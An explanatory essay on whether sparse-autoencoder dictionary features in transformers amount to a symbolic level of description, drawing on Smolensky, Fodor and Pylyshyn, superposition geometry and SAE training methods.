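# Whether sparse dictionary features restore a symbolic level of description in transformers

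## Symbols, connectionist networks and transformer activations

A symbolic level of description explains a system in terms of tokens that stand for things, combine into larger expressions and are processed according to their form. Digital computers have such a level, so a programmer can explain what a program does by following its variables and expressions, without considering the voltages that carry them. Artificial neural networks compute with long lists of numbers, and it is much less clear whether they have a symbolic level. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that they have no complete and precise description in terms of concepts. Researchers have since reopened the question for transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, by identifying directions in their internal states that each seem to respond to one describable thing.

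One such direction comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds each of the model's internal states as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. One entry responded most strongly to text that essentially always referred to the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and tourist attractions. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. On the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge, it was the most active entry in Chinese, Russian, Greek and every other language the team tried. When the team held the entry at ten times its maximum value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

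A dictionary feature consists of a direction and a value that measures how strongly the direction is present on a given input. One such feature is aptly labeled "Golden Gate Bridge". Whether it is also a symbol depends on what a symbol has to do besides having an apt label, and on what a direction in a transformer is.

### Classical symbol systems

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, defines a physical symbol system. Its symbols are physical patterns. Instances of these symbols, called tokens, form expressions when they are physically related, for example by being next to one another. The system also contains processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Some expressions designate processes, and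 the system interprets them by carrying out those processes. Any symbol may designate any expression, expressions persist until a process changes them, and the system can hold an essentially unbounded number of them. General-purpose computers come close to meeting this definition, and Newell and Simon conjectured that anything with general intelligence would meet it.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn reduced what they called the classical view of the mind to two claims. The first is that some representations are atomic and others are complex, with parts that are themselves representations. In this view, the meaning of a complex representation depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged. The second is that mental operations apply to representations on the basis of this structure.

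They illustrate both claims with a machine that writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form P&Q ("P and Q") appears, the machine writes P. Given "it is raining and the bridge is open", it writes "it is raining". Given (A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F), where ∨ means "or", the same operation yields (A∨B∨C). The operation uses no information about rain or bridges. It requires only an expression, of any length, on each side of the "&" sign. The token of A&B on the tape also literally contains a token of A.

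A network can draw the same inference without any of this if activity in a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". No part of the "A&B" node is an "A" node; only the label has that structure. An engineer could relabel every node at random and the network would run exactly as before. Changing the expressions on the tape, by contrast, changes what the tape machine does, and Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that even replacing an expression with a synonym affects the course of its computation. An apt label for a dictionary feature is therefore little evidence of symbolic structure, since the person studying the network supplies the label.

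Fodor and Pylyshyn intend their two claims to be about physical structure. The physical state for P&Q must consist of the states for P and Q in a certain physical relation, and that relation must be the same, or at least have the same function, whatever P and Q are. These physical relations must also cause the system's behaviour, so a device that contained well-formed expressions but ran without regard to their structure would not be classical.

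A classical symbol is a discrete token that has a meaning, combines with others according to a syntax, and takes part in processes that depend on its form.

### Connectionist networks

A connectionist network consists of many simple units, each with a number called its activity. A unit typically multiplies each activity it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs are good enough. The design contains no symbols, but someone who studies a trained network may find that one unit, or a pattern over many units, corresponds to a particular thing in the world.

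A representation is distributed when its pattern extends over many units. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that such a representation can have many parts without having a syntax, because a part counts as a constituent only if it is itself a representation. A pattern for A&B that covers a thousand units may have no such parts, and would then be as atomic as a single node.

### Vectors, directions and bases

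The internal states of a transformer are vectors, or lists of numbers. Each state contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the geometry. The vector x = (3, 4) is an arrow that goes three steps to the right and four up. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A direction is an arrow of length 1, such as u = (0.6, 0.8).

The dot product measures how far a vector extends along a direction. One multiplies the matching entries and adds the results:

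x · u = 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

The whole length of x lies along u. The direction v = (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to u, and its dot product with x is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, so x does not extend along v at all. The vector y = (4, 3) extends 4.8 along u and 1.4 along v. If u were the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, both x and y would have a large "bridge" component, but a reader would need both entries of each vector to determine this.

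The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For x and y it is 24/25, or 0.96. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of word vectors, where "age" and "epoch" point in similar directions while "coffee" and "epoch" do so much less.

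A basis is a set of directions from which one can build every vector in exactly one way. In the familiar basis of the plane, (1, 0) and (0, 1), x has the coordinates 3 and 4. The directions u and v also form a basis, in which x has the coordinates 5 and 0. Both pairs of coordinates describe the same vector and contain the same information. If the set has more directions than the space has dimensions, there can be more than one way to build a vector. With (1, 0), (0, 1) and u all available, x can be written as either 5u or 3(1, 0) + 4(0, 1), so choosing between them requires a further principle. A preference for few active entries would select 5u, and an SAE makes this kind of choice.

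### What a transformer holds and does

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. (Newell and Simon's "token" meant an instance of any symbol.) The pieces need not be meaningful. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. Its input and output are discrete and look like symbols, but the dispute is about the computation between them.

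What lies between them is one vector per token, which each layer revises. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model holds for each item in its vocabulary. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so that at any point the stream is simply the sum of the embedding and all the layers' outputs up to there. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The activation vector is the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. For a single token, and leaving aside some rescaling, a layer does this:

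x′ = x + (attention output)

x″ = x′ + (MLP output)

Attention moves information between tokens. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which the vector for "it" needs information from the vector for "class". Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three shorter vectors from every token's vector: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much weight the other token gets. The head then adds up the weighted values, and the result goes into the stream.

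The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. It maps the vector to a longer list, typically four times as long, applies a non-linear function to each number in the list, maps the result back to the original length and adds it to the stream. The numbers in the longer list are the activities of the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a vector for each vocabulary item and turns these scores into probabilities.

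Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because layers take their input from it and add their output to it through linear maps. If one rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that interacts with it to match, the model would behave just as before. There is therefore no more reason to expect the 300th number in an activation vector to mean something than the amount along any other direction.

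A single neuron in a language model rarely responds to only one concept, although one might expect to find symbols in MLP neurons because the non-linear function acts on each of them individually. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which the model encodes more features than it has dimensions and so spreads each feature over many neurons. When Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of their features with every neuron in the preceding layers, 82% of the features had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement for general readers, likewise refers to "a specific combination of neurons" for the bridge.

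Neurons can still be useful units of description. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement, and that neurons gave as sparse an account as SAE features. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites related evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which short descriptions of neurons predict their strong activations.

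### Six tests for a dictionary feature

The tape machine has several properties that a transformer might have separately, so the question whether dictionary features are symbols divides into six.

A symbol must stand for something. Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey describes two conditions on which theories of representation have largely converged: a state must carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information in its further processing. The state must also be capable of being wrong about that thing, or it would not represent it. Smolensky's claim adds a further condition because it concerns concepts that a person would use for the task. A feature might satisfy the general conditions while standing for something that no person has a concept of.

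A description is exact if it leaves out nothing that affects the output. The expression on the tape and the rule together determine what the machine writes next. A list of active features would likewise have to determine the transformer's output, with nothing else in the activation vector affecting it.

The tape machine also has a stable alphabet that existed before anyone studied it. Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary, and Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. If features are the transformer's symbols, the same features should appear at every dictionary size.

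A programmer can ignore a computer's voltages because the program is an autonomous level of description. For an account in terms of features to be autonomous, it would have to support explanations and predictions without reference to the underlying numbers. It would also have to do more than express those numbers in new coordinates, as when rotating the axes turns (3, 4) into (5, 0).

To have a syntax, features would have to combine into structures that contain them as constituents. "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" contain the same words, so a code that recorded only which words were present could not tell them apart.

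Finally, rules concern the steps from one state to the next. The tape machine applies one operation to every expression of the form P&Q, and a transformer would need equally general operations over features. It would not need to store the rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn state explicitly that a classical system may follow rules it does not represent, provided that its processes respond to structure.

Features could pass some of these tests and fail others. Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguish theories that posit symbols from theories that posit symbol systems, and only the second kind requires a syntax. If a transformer passed all six tests, their argument would raise the question of whether the network is anything more than the hardware on which a classical machine runs.

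## Smolensky's subsymbolic thesis and what would overturn it

In the 1980s, many advocates of symbolic AI accepted connectionist networks as a new kind of hardware for running symbolic programs. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) set out what would have to be true for the networks to be a rival to those programs. He formulated this position without arguing that it was correct, and he listed his doubts, such as whether networks have enough computational power for high-level cognitive tasks. He was writing about human cognition and the small networks that modelled it, but the position also applies to transformers because it concerns systems that compute with large vectors of activities and learned connection strengths.

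### Following rules and using intuition

A physics student who has just learned Ohm's law can write it down, put in the numbers and solve for the unknown. Smolensky attributes this ability to a "conscious rule interpreter", which carries out explicit instructions one at a time. Explicit rules are useful in a culture because many people can learn them, different people can check whether a conclusion follows, and novices can apply them. These rules use the concepts people consciously use to think about the task, and a description that uses those concepts is a conceptual-level description.

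He assigns everything else to an "intuitive processor", which handles perception, practised movement, fluent speech and an expert's sense of how to approach a problem. Cognitive scientists had traditionally assumed that this processor also follows rules, but unconsciously, and that the symbols in those rules stand for roughly the concepts people use consciously. Connectionists mostly gave up this assumption because AI systems built on it seemed too brittle to match human experts, writing down rules for common sense looked impractical, and it had yielded almost no insight into how the brain represents knowledge.

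Smolensky's thesis covers only the intuitive processor. He expects conceptual-level rules to describe conscious rule-following with reasonable precision, even when a network carries it out. A network that can use language could store a verbal rule as a pattern of activity, retrieve it when its condition holds, and execute the action it describes. A transformer that writes out a calculation step by step and reads its own text back in resembles this case, so it would not count against him if the written steps followed rules. Evidence against his thesis would have to come from the computation that produces each token.

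### The subsymbolic hypothesis

Smolensky builds his alternative from three hypotheses. One is that the state of the intuitive processor is a vector with one number for each unit, that a differential equation governs how the vector changes, and that the equation's parameters are the system's knowledge. He accepts discrete time steps as approximations to continuous change. A transformer layer has a similar form, since it adds an increment to the current vector, although each layer has its own weights.

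Smolensky also hypothesizes that conscious concepts correspond to "complex patterns of activity over many units", with each unit taking part in many such patterns. He argues that if the units' operations are simple, their meanings must be more complicated. In a symbolic program, each symbol stands for one concept, but the program can manipulate symbols in essentially arbitrary ways. A connectionist unit can only carry out its one simple calculation. If each unit also stood for one word-like concept, the network could do little more than let concepts activate their associates. That might explain how fast people name words, but it could not explain how they answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

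Smolensky's remaining hypothesis is that a complete, formal and precise account of the intuitive processor is "generally tractable" only in terms of the units, not in terms of concepts. He combines all three hypotheses into the subsymbolic hypothesis, which is that the intuitive processor is "a subconceptual connectionist dynamical system" that "does not admit a complete, formal, and precise conceptual-level description".

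The qualifiers "complete", "formal" and "precise" matter because Smolensky expects useful conceptual-level descriptions to exist. He expects each to have at least one of three defects: it covers only some aspects of the processing, describes behaviour in loose qualitative terms, or holds only under idealized conditions. The two formulations also differ in strength. "Generally tractable" allows for exceptions and concerns what people can feasibly work out, while "does not admit" sounds like a claim that no description meeting all three qualifiers exists.

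### Three levels

Smolensky places the subconceptual level between the neural and the conceptual level. His example is a network by Rumelhart and McClelland that turns English verb stems into past tenses. At the conceptual level, the network turns "go" into "went". At the subconceptual level, "go" is a large pattern over fine-grained sound features, such as roundedness between a preceding front sound and a following back sound. The neural level would describe the neurons of a person doing the same task. The network omits most of what is known about neurons, including their spatial positions and their many types of signal. In a commentary, the linguist Lakoff compares the three levels to the subatomic, atomic and molecular levels in physics, since all three describe the same physical brain.

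The conceptual level describes a symbolic program exactly, but only the subconceptual level describes a connectionist network exactly. The conceptual level approximates the network well when it follows conscious rules and roughly when it works by intuition. Smolensky adds that predicting high-level behaviour requires no level below the highest exact one, which is why a programmer can ignore voltages. For a transformer, the activations and weights form an exact level by construction, so the chips that compute them are irrelevant to predicting its behaviour. If dictionary features with conceptual meanings also gave an exact description, one could ignore the activations too.

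### Newtonian rules in a quantum system

Smolensky's approximation thesis is that conceptual-level rules hold only approximately, while the precise laws hold at the subconceptual level. He likens symbolic models to Newtonian mechanics and subsymbolic models to quantum mechanics. Newtonian mechanics predicts the motion of billiard balls extremely well, but the underlying laws are those of quantum mechanics, and Newtonian predictions fail for electrons. He rejects the comparison to a program and its compiled machine code, because the machine code carries out the program exactly.

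Smolensky illustrates the thesis with a network that he and Mary Riley built to answer questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if one resistance goes up. One set of units represents changes in current, voltage and resistance. Each unit in a second set represents a combination of changes that the laws of circuits allow. Ohm's law corresponds to many of these combinations, so no single unit contains it. While the network computes an answer, its units change their values hundreds of times, and occasionally part of the network settles on part of the solution. These steps resemble the application of rules, and they occur in essentially the same order as in a symbolic program that reasons forward from the given facts.

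If the problem is well posed and the network has unlimited time, it provably reaches the correct answer, as though Ohm's law were written inside it. Given contradictory information, the network settles into a state that satisfies as many constraints as possible, even if this violates Ohm's law, whereas a logical system could deduce anything. With too little time, the network makes more errors. The rules therefore describe its behaviour only in the limit of well-posed problems and unlimited time. Limitivism is the general view that networks approach symbol systems only in such a limit. The example shows that approximate rules can arise in this way, but not that they must, especially since Riley and Smolensky built the circuit knowledge into the network by hand.

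### Concepts were already vectors

Smolensky's position is compatible with interpretable directions. If a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, it is a vector, and one should expect to find vectors that correspond to concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is such a pattern. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) classes SAEs among the methods that treat an activation vector as a sum of vectors for individual concepts. Smolensky, a co-author, wrote in 1988 that one can approximately analyze a network's states as such sums.

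Smolensky also described a way of finding a concept's vector, which he took from a suggestion by Pylyshyn. One takes the network's pattern for "cup with coffee" and subtracts its pattern for "cup without coffee". Suppose six units stand for a flat-topped brown liquid, a brown liquid with curved sides, a brown liquid touching porcelain, a hot liquid, an upright container with a handle, and a burnt smell. Then:

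(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) − (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1)

The result represents coffee in the context of a cup, since it includes contact with porcelain. Starting from "can with coffee" would give a different vector, and starting from "tree with coffee" would give an even more different one. Smolensky is willing to call each of these vectors a symbol for coffee in its context. Their common part causes the network to process them in similar ways, so it plays nearly the same role as the identical tokens of "coffee" in a symbolic system. Unlike those tokens, the vectors change internally from one context to the next.

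An SAE could easily hide this difference, because each dictionary entry has the same direction wherever it is active. An SAE trained on Smolensky's coffee vectors might use one entry for the part they share and leave the rest to other entries or to the reconstruction error, the part of each vector that it fails to rebuild. The dictionary could therefore contain a fixed "coffee" direction even if the network's representation of coffee varies.

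The coffee example also shows that a feature can have a clear verbal label and still lie below the conceptual level. Smolensky admits that his six features are too coarse to be truly subconceptual, but he uses them because they are finer than the concept of coffee. He does the same with another network, which has forty units with labels such as "has-ceiling" and "contains-toilet" but no unit for bathrooms or offices. Given a ceiling and an oven, it settles on a state that includes a coffee pot and excludes a computer, as if it had a stored description of kitchens. So whether a feature is conceptual depends on the task. A dictionary feature for contact between liquid and porcelain would be easy to label, but it would not be the concept a person uses to order coffee.

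Smolensky considered it one of the main tasks of connectionist research to determine which patterns correspond to which concepts, but he had no general method for doing so. One approach he proposed was to analyze the representations that networks develop in training. SAEs do this on a large scale, so a dictionary of interpretable directions could as easily be a success for his programme as a refutation of it.

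### Objections to the levels

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with commentaries. In a draft of one commentary, *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, McCarthy (1987) found a level between symbols and neurons plausible enough to explore. He was even more interested in the conjecture that the symbolic level is not self-sufficient.

Several commentators doubted that fine-grained meanings establish a separate level. The philosophers Antony and Levine point out that symbolic theories have long used elements that people are not conscious of, as when phonologists analyze the parts of words into smaller units of sound. Chandrasekaran, Goel and Allemang similarly argue that any success of the past-tense network may be due as much to the choice of sound features as to the connectionist machinery, and that an ordinary algorithm could use the same features. Smolensky's article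 partly answers this objection, since he defines the subsymbolic paradigm by meaning and processing together. Computers and networks can simulate each other, so he regards the form of the processing on its own as a "nonissue". The objection still limits what a dictionary can show, because a list of features does not settle whether a description is symbolic until one knows how the network processes them.

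Antony and Levine also pose a dilemma. If symbolic and connectionist theories describe different levels, they do not conflict, and the network merely implements the symbolic processes. If they do conflict, then structured symbols and the operations on them do not exist, and a symbolic theory can be "approximately true" only in the sense that it gets the outputs right. Smolensky rejects the idea that networks merely implement exact symbolic programs, and says that if it were correct, it would be "a genuine defeat" for his research programme. His circuit network also suggests a third possibility. It settles on intermediate results in nearly the same order as the steps of a symbolic program, so the rules describe more than its outputs, but they do not govern it exactly.

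The philosopher Cleland questions whether exactness matters so much for explanation. She borrows an example from Hilary Putnam, in which a cubical peg slightly less than an inch wide passes through a square hole an inch wide but not through a round hole an inch in diameter. The rigidity and shape of the objects explain this, even if one could in principle deduce it from the physics of their particles. In the same way, concepts might explain behaviour better than units do. Smolensky can accept much of this. He writes that successful lower-level theories usually enrich higher-level ones instead of replacing them, and that a science of language should consist of laws stated in words as far as possible. Features could therefore explain a transformer's behaviour well even if the approximation thesis is true.

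Lloyd warns connectionists not to stake their programme on the failure of conceptual-level theories, since someone may yet find a precise one. He hopes that connectionists will find it themselves and that its laws will be distinctly connectionist. Smolensky leaves some room for this by allowing that patterns with conceptual meanings may approximately obey the same kind of laws as units do, with activity passing from one pattern to another. An exact account in terms of features could therefore refute the approximation thesis without showing that transformers contain classical symbols.

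Dietrich and Fields object to inferring what is possible from what is tractable. They argue that one could calculate a network's behaviour in terms of concepts to any desired precision, given its exact equations and a fixed mapping from activity patterns to concepts. An SAE with labelled features supplies such a mapping. Smolensky's argument does concern feasibility, since he says that analysts can typically compute the interactions between patterns only approximately. But the calculation that Dietrich and Fields describe runs through the units at every step and translates the result into concepts at the end, whereas a conceptual-level law would have to predict the later concepts directly from the earlier ones.

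### What would count against each claim

A critic could deny any of three claims: that units lack conceptual meaning, that conceptual-level laws are only approximate, or that no complete, formal and precise conceptual description exists. In a purely linear network, where each unit's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs, individual units could lack conceptual meaning even though the laws for concepts were exact. Smolensky notes that the conceptual level of such a network obeys laws of exactly the same form as the subconceptual level, a result he connects with his 1986 analysis of these networks.

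The claim about units concerns neurons, and dictionary features are usually directions across many neurons. The most direct evidence against it would be single neurons that respond to a concept people use for the task and affect the output accordingly. Dreyfus and Dreyfus propose that a unit represents a context-free feature only if some part of the input fixes its activity whatever the rest of the input is. A critic who relies on SAEs has to argue that dictionary features, rather than neurons, are the right units. For that to be true, the transformer itself would have to compute with those directions, and the directions would need meanings at the conceptual level and interactions about as simple as those between units. Such a finding would undermine Smolensky's trade-off, because the network would perform complex tasks with both simple meanings and simple operations.

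A small example shows what would refute the approximation thesis. Let a network's state be two numbers, (a, b), where a measures a concept and b has no conceptual meaning, and let each step turn (a, b) into (a + b, b). The states (1, 0) and (1, 2) have the same a, but after one step a is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second, so no law about a alone can be exact. If b is always tiny, "a stays the same" is a good approximation over a few steps, which is all that Smolensky claims for conceptual-level laws. Now suppose that each step also rounds the first number to the nearest whole number. If a starts as a whole number and b is smaller than one half in size, a never changes and the law is exact, even though b is still present. Digital circuits similarly restore each voltage to a standard level before small errors build up.

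Evidence against the thesis would therefore have to show that whatever the features leave out makes no difference to later features or to the output. A small average error is not enough, because Smolensky expects good approximations under favourable conditions. The decisive tests would use unfavourable conditions, such as contradictory or very unusual inputs, where his circuit network stopped following Ohm's law. McCoy and colleagues replaced the process by which several language models form certain representations with one equation based on symbolic structures, and the models' behaviour remained "largely unchanged". This result strongly supports a close symbolic approximation, which is compatible with what Smolensky wrote in 1988.

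A dictionary with no reconstruction error would pass this test too easily, because one could recover the activation vector from the features, run the network for a step and translate the result back into features. The resulting law would be exact, but it might only restate the network's own equations in new coordinates. It would refute Smolensky only if people could state and use it in terms of the concepts the features stand for.

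The claim that no complete, formal and precise conceptual description exists is the hardest to refute with partial results. A critic would have to produce such a description for something a transformer does intuitively, such as continuing an ordinary sentence, and it would have to cover everything that affects the output in that domain. Its concepts would have to be precise, as well as its numbers. A feature's activation value may be exact to many decimal places while its label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", fits only the inputs that activate it most strongly. A rule that uses the value is formal and precise, but it is conceptual only to the extent that the label is accurate. One complete and precise conceptual description would refute the claim for that task, but Smolensky's more careful claim is only that such descriptions are not "generally tractable". To refute that, a critic would need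 descriptions for many tasks, each small enough for people to work with. A dictionary of 34 million features might be no easier to reason about than the activations it describes.

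## How sparse autoencoders extract features from superposed activations

The case for using sparse autoencoders to find a transformer's concepts depends on two hypotheses about activation vectors. Templeton and colleagues name both as the basis of their work on Claude 3 Sonnet.

The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents each property of its input along a fixed direction. An activation vector x is then approximately a weighted sum:

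x ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Each w is a direction, and each a measures how strongly one property is present, with 0 meaning absent. A model feature is a variable of this kind that the transformer itself uses. If the hypothesis is true, a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge adds some amount of the same vector whether the rest of the text is about traffic or tourism.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a vision transformer in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added its vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum approximated its vector for a picture of both. Over ten further examples, the match was much better than their baseline, whereas adding the pictures pixel by pixel gave no such match. They trace the principle to Smolensky (1990), who defined such a code as one in which the vector for "A and B" is the vector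 for A plus the vector for B.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An m-dimensional space can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so some directions in any larger set must overlap. The overlaps can be small, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things do not by themselves prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that lie along the axes of a plane, one per neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. The paper's definition of superposition therefore requires that the directions overlap and that some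 method can still read each feature's value accurately.

Elhage and others reported in 2022 that small networks learn to overlap their features in this way when each feature is rarely active. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) supports some of those findings with proofs. Its bounds on the network's error are tight when features are very rare.

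### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose that a network has two dimensions and needs to represent three features: the Golden Gate Bridge, DNA sequences and Arabic script. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart, which some of the small networks of 2022 did:

bridge = (0, 1), DNA = (0.87, −0.5), Arabic = (−0.87, −0.5)

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −½. The value read for a feature is the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, or 0 if that product is negative.

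| Active features, each with value 1 | Activation vector | Dot products (bridge, DNA, Arabic) | Read-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | (0, 1) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bridge and DNA | (0.87, 0.5) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| Bridge, DNA and Arabic | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only the bridge is active, the overlaps with DNA and Arabic are negative, so the threshold removes them and the read-out is exact. When the bridge and DNA are both active, each read-out is reduced by half of the other feature's value, which can erase a weak feature. For example, with the bridge at 1 and DNA at 0.4, the read-outs are 0.8 and 0. When all three features are equally active, their directions cancel, and the activation vector is the same as if none were active.

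A better method could still recover the bridge and DNA from (0.87, 0.5) if it assumed that at most two features were active and that none had a negative value, because only one such combination produces the vector. No method can recover all three values when all three features are active, because raising every value by the same amount leaves the vector unchanged. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same geometry with values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, for which the read-outs are 0.3, 0 and 0. Values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same vector.

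The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 99% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. If each is active on half of inputs, that share falls to 43%.

The threshold is also essential. Shi and colleagues consider two on-or-off features that point in opposite directions along a single line. A purely linear read-out explains only half of the variance in each feature, however rare the features are. A read-out with a threshold approaches a perfect score as they become rarer.

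### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Unlike in the example, the directions in a trained transformer are unknown, so an SAE has to learn them from activation vectors. Researchers run the transformer on a large amount of text, record its vectors at one place in the network, and train the SAE to reconstruct them. The transformer's weights do not change.

The SAE's encoder computes a value for each dictionary feature:

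fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector and bᵢ is a learned number called a bias. The function ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with 0. In the example, every unwanted overlap was negative, so ReLU sets it to 0. A negative bias can also remove small positive overlaps, but it lowers the genuine values too.

The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from these values:

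x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The vectors d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions in the dictionary, and c is a constant offset. If every direction has length 1, training minimizes the average of this loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Without the penalty, a dictionary with a positive and a negative entry for each coordinate could rebuild every vector perfectly and reveal nothing about it.

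The penalty leads an SAE to represent the vector (3, 4) as 5(0.6, 0.8) rather than 3(1, 0) + 4(0, 1), since it is 5λ for the single entry and 7λ for the pair. It also makes the SAE learn to underestimate how strongly a feature is present. With λ = 1, an activation of 5 gives a loss of 5, while an activation of 4.5 adds a squared reconstruction error of 0.25 but lowers the total loss to 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75.

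Later designs avoid this by controlling sparsity differently. Suppose an encoder's raw scores for four entries are 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5. ReLU keeps 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to 0, so with k = 2 it keeps 3.0 and 1.2. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each entry, leaves scores above it unchanged and sets the others to 0. With every threshold at 1, it also keeps 3.0 and 1.2, whereas a ReLU with a bias of −1 would reduce them to 2.0 and 0.2. If the two highest scores were instead 0.9 and 0.4, TopK would still keep both and JumpReLU would keep neither. TopK needs no sparsity penalty because k fixes the number of active entries. JumpReLU training penalizes the number of active entries instead of the sum of their values.

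The experimenter chooses the layer, the text, the type of autoencoder, the number of dictionary entries (the width), and the level of sparsity through λ or k. Training determines the directions, the encoder's weights and biases, and any thresholds. After training, people or language models label each entry by examining the inputs on which it is active.

Researchers have no agreed way to make these choices. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found no satisfactory single measure of a good dictionary, so it combined manual inspection, reconstruction loss, counts of how often features activated, and tests on toy models with known features. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a guide, but had "little confidence that it is optimal".

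### When sparse coding recovers the true directions

An SAE can rebuild activation vectors well without finding the model's features, because different dictionaries can produce the same vectors. Extracting the features requires finding their directions and, given those directions, determining which features are active.

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gives conditions under which feature values can be recovered when the feature directions are known. Suppose that at most k of n features are active at once. If the directions satisfy a condition called restricted isometry, which roughly means that sums of a few of them keep their expected lengths, then a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to recover every value exactly. Suitable random directions meet this condition. This method requires solving an optimization problem for each input. A single linear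 map avoids the optimization, but it recovers the values only approximately and needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as k². For a million features with 100 active, ignoring constant factors, the first method needs about 900 dimensions and the linear map about 10,000.

An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a simple non-linear function, so the guarantee for optimization does not apply to it. Bricken and colleagues chose this weaker method partly because they worried that a more powerful algorithm could recover features that the transformer itself could not access. An SAE is structured like the transformer's MLP layers, so they expected the two to have similar abilities.

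Finding unknown directions requires further assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that its training algorithm, which adjusts each entry's bias to keep its activity sparse, recovers all the true features if every activation vector is a sparse sum of the true directions, no feature has a negative value, and the data meet several statistical conditions. Without the ban on negative values, "bridge and DNA" in the triangle example could be described more briefly as −1 times Arabic.

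Cui and colleagues obtain a less favourable result for autoencoders that minimize reconstruction error without a penalty. For arrangements such as the triangle, they derive an optimal solution in which the dictionary contains the true directions but the encoder computes the wrong values when several features are active. Their proof that the solution is unique and the values are exact covers only the limit of extreme sparsity, where an input almost never contains more than one feature.

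Transformers are probably not in that limit. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet averaged somewhat fewer than 300 active features per token. This may not be a problem if features with strongly overlapping directions are rarely active together, but someone would have to show this for the transformer in question. Shi and colleagues stress that these theorems apply to a model's activations only if the activations satisfy the theorems' assumptions, or if someone proves that violating them does little harm. They also stress that a recognizable feature label is not evidence of either.

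For transformers, the conditions remain working assumptions. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a large set of SAEs for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, lists four: activations break down into independent features, each feature is a direction, few features are active at once, and there are more features than dimensions. *Llama Scope* acknowledges counterexamples but still considers the framework valuable.

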